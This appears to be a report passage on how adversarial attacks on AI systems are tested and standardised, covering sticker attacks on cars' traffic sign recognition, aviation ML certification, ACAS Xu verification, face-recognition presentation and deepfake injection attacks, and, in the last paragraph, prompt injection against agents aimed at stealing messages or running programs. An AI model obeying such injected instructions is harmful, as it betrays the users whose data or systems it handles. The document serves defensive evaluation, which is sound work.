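In most research on altered traffic signs, researchers attack models they run themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on cars sold to the public. They presented the results at a security conference in February 2025.

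The team borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, including one that recognises both. The attacks used stickers designed to hide a sign from the car. The team did not know how the cars' software worked, so it optimised the stickers against two publicly available image models and hoped that they would also fool the cars. Three attacks, two image models and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times.

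The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with each car starting about 50 metres from the sign and travelling at 5 miles an hour. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed every unaltered sign.

| Attack | Success on other research models, as originally reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
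|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. That car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars.

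The 6.67% should not reassure a carmaker much, because it is an average over combinations and an attacker needs only one that works. Anyone who rents the vulnerable car for a weekend could find out which sticker keeps it from detecting a stop sign. Three runs are also very few. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory partly explains the low success rate. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to fool it at every moment of the approach. If the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign, and a sticker worked 90% of the time at each, the sticker would hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. Memory helps attacks that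 make a car detect a sign that isn't there. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that fooled the car only 10% of the time at each chance would succeed at least once in 65% of approaches.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier attacks to account for this, some success rates fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the whole model. But memory cannot fully explain the results on the four cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it.

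The team also did not drive at normal speed, in rain or at night, or try fake signs on the cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high, because they counted the sales of five brands but tested only four, including the fifth only to conceal which four those were. Even the four largest of the five account for only about 30%, and the team tested a single model from each brand.

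The main lesson for standards is that a test should cover the whole car, because a good or bad result for the model alone is a poor guide to what the car will do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on a complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. It also cites a study by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

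### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation authorities normally expect a developer to trace software back to written requirements, so that a reviewer can see why each part is there. This does not work for a neural network, whose millions of learned numbers have no individual purpose. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examines whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need.

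SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the US and Europe, have run this committee jointly since 2019. The new standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, gives guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, a 2022 article, presents the development process meant to form the standard's core. At that time SAE called the document AS6983, but it has since changed the prefix from AS, for an aerospace standard, to ARP, for a recommended practice.

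The general idea is to control the data and the training as strictly as engineers control code. Suppose a company develops a system that finds the runway in camera images. It would first define the conditions in which the system has to work, perhaps daylight, at least 5 kilometres of visibility and a certain range of approach angles. It would then:

1. show that its images cover those conditions;
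2. train the model and test it on images that it kept apart;
3. transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and test it again.

This process should reveal a model that fails in low sun or on wet tarmac. It would probably miss one that fails when someone paints a particular pattern beside the runway, because no collection of ordinary landings contains that pattern. Existing aviation security standards concentrate on unauthorised electronic interference with aircraft systems, which doesn't clearly include paint on the ground. EUROCAE has planned a separate report on information security for AI-based systems, which could settle whether such attacks are covered.

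The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules that such standards would help developers meet. It sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people: those that assist a person, those that work with one, and advanced automation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA's first proposal covers the first two groups and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply those standards to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper, which gives more detailed guidance, to cover advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

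| Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | In progress in August 2025, with publication targeted for June 2026 |
| EUROCAE report on information security for AI | Draft, due at the end of 2026 |
| EASA concept paper | Extended in June 2026 |
| EASA's first proposal for AI rules | Published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded in September |
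| EASA's second proposal | Planned |

The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. SAE Update (2024) reported in February 2024 that the committee was already preparing the text for a ballot. The committee had also compared its objectives with those in EASA's concept paper, so developers should not have to meet two unrelated sets of requirements. The target date for the standard comes from slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), and the date for the security report comes from a EUROCAE list.

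EASA may certify an AI system before the rules are complete. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency might in early 2026 certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft, with continued safety assessment in service.

### A proof about a collision-avoidance network

The best-known case of formal verification also comes from aviation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used the solver Reluplex to examine an experimental set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The networks were a compact replacement for a very large table of advice.

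There were 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. Each network took as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scored five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn was necessary.

One property was that a network should never choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The team proved this property for all 42 networks it checked.

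However, the proof covers only cases where the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at more than about 950 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. The proof does not cover the advice at two miles, when a turn would still help.

The solver had less success with other properties. One limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that ruled out strong turns when the aircraft were at very different altitudes. For another, it found a counterexample, an input for which the network gave advice the property did not allow.

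Even a complete set of proofs would cover only the networks' calculations. If an attacker sends false position signals, the network can give advice that was proven correct for the false position, even though the aircraft is somewhere else.

### How laboratories test face recognition

Face recognition can also be attacked with objects placed in front of a camera, and the standards bodies have agreed on a test for this. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (current edition 2023) covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor something meant to mislead it, either to pass as another person or to avoid recognition. The standard applies to biometrics in general, including fingerprints.

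The tester first sorts attacks into types by how someone makes them. Printed photographs are one type, videos on a screen another, and silicone masks a third. For each type, the laboratory makes several examples and presents them to the system many times. It then reports these error rates:

| Error rate | Abbreviation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate | APCER | Share of attacks of one type that the attack detector takes for a genuine person |
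| Bona fide presentation classification error rate | BPCER | Share of genuine attempts that the detector takes for attacks |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate | IAPAR | Share of impostor attacks that get through the whole system |

The first and third can differ considerably, because a poor mask might get past the detector but not look enough like the victim for the system to accept it.

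A supplier has to report the first two together, because a detector that rejected everyone would stop every attack. Genuine users usually far outnumber attackers, so even a small error rate among them matters. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a bank account and 100 of them are attackers. If the detector misses 1% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of genuine users, it catches 99 attackers and turns away 2,997 genuine applicants. About 97% of the people it rejects are genuine, so the bank needs another way for them to prove who they are.

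ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report but sets no pass mark. Certification programmes, customers and official guidelines set their own. NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines, for instance, recommended that a system stop at least 90% of attacks of each relevant type, and required testers to follow the standard. When a supplier advertises that its product "complies with ISO/IEC 30107-3", a buyer should ask which attacks the laboratory tried, how often they succeeded and how many genuine users the system rejected.

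Independent laboratories, many of them accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, carry out these tests. In the US, a NIST programme grants the accreditation. Accreditation shows that a laboratory works competently, but the laboratory may still be testing against a weak list of attacks. Laboratories often group attacks into levels by cost, skill and preparation time, so a system that passes against paper photographs may still fail against custom silicone masks.

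### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a laboratory presents printed photographs 300 times and the system accepts none. The measured error rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

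The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that photographs like these succeed less than about 1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit.

A 1% success rate is low for a single attempt but can let many attacks through in practice. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in half a year. If 1% of those had succeeded, more than 800 would have got through.

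The bound also applies only to the type of attack that the laboratory tested. These invented results show why the standard reports each type separately:

| Attack type | Attempts | Accepted | Measured rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Video on a screen | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Paper mask | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Silicone mask | 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |

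Across all attack types, the system accepted 3 of 930 attacks, or 0.3%. A supplier could advertise that figure, but an attacker would choose the most effective type rather than a random one. The table also shows a perfect score against silicone masks, but the laboratory knows least about this attack because the masks are expensive and it tried few of them.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often doubtful. If the laboratory made ten masks and showed each 30 times, the 300 attempts are strong evidence about those ten masks but much weaker evidence about an eleventh. In the worst case, each mask either always works or never does, so the laboratory effectively has ten results, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. A good report therefore states how many different masks and people the laboratory used.

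### Video that never passes through the camera

Someone who opens a bank account on a phone or laptop controls the device and can bypass its camera. In an injection attack, software takes the place of the camera and sends the bank a recorded or computer-generated video. A detector that looks for the edges of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss the attack, because nobody held anything up to a lens. A supplier's product can therefore have excellent results under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and provide no protection against this attack.

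In 2024, CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a Technical Specification on detecting injected biometric data. It separates how the attacker gets the data in, for example with a virtual camera, from what the attacker puts in, such as a deepfake, so a laboratory can test combinations of the two. ISO and IEC are developing an international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 25456.

The division is useful because the two parts need different defences. A bank can check that its app is unmodified and that the video comes from a real camera, and it can also look for signs that the video was computer-generated. The app and camera checks keep working when deepfakes improve.

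Error rates are harder to interpret for injection attacks. If a virtual camera gets past the app's checks once, it will probably do so every time on the same kind of phone, so repeating the attack 300 times would add little. The laboratory learns more by trying many methods on many devices. Its result is then more like a penetration test report, which lists the methods that worked, than a percentage.

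### Why other AI guidance has no such numbers

Biometric systems are unusually well suited to numerical testing. The system makes one decision, and the tester knows the right answer because they know who is wearing a mask. The attacks are physical objects that a second laboratory can copy. Suppliers also had long experience of reporting errors, since nobody expected a face or fingerprint system to be perfect and buyers always asked how often it confused two people. Banks, phone makers and governments all buy much the same function, so it was worth agreeing on one test.

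ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies what testers count and how they report it, but leaves the acceptable attack success rate to others who know the use. EN 304 223 covers systems too varied for a single rate to suit them all, but general AI guidance could also standardize testing and reporting without deciding in advance how much risk a hospital or a bank should accept.

Road signs would be the easiest place to start. Wang and colleagues already sorted attacks by method, counted failures of the whole car and checked that it recognised unaltered signs. With 300 runs for each of their 30 combinations instead of three, they could have put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of attacks that never worked. At five minutes a run, though, the 9,000 runs would take 750 hours. Carmakers could do many of these runs in simulation and repeat a sample on the road to confirm the results.

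An attacker can optimise a sticker, unlike a mask, against one particular model, so if the test used a fixed set of printed stickers, every carmaker would soon prepare for them. The standard would instead have to specify the attacker's resources, such as full knowledge of the model and two weeks of work, and have the laboratory make new stickers for each car. To keep differences in skill between laboratories from distorting the results, they could regularly test the same reference car and compare their success rates.

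A similar test of the X-ray classifier could use altered images instead of stickers and measure the share of healthy patients wrongly moved up the queue, rather than user rejections. The limits would fit naturally in the prEN 18282 clause on acceptance criteria.

Prompt injection is the hardest case because an attacker can word an instruction in countless ways, and whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A tester can still sort attacks by aim, such as stealing messages or running a program, and report each type separately, as CAISI did when it found large differences between attacker tasks. But 300 failed attempts at stealing messages would put a bound on the success rate only for similar attempts, and the next attacker may use wording unlike any of them.
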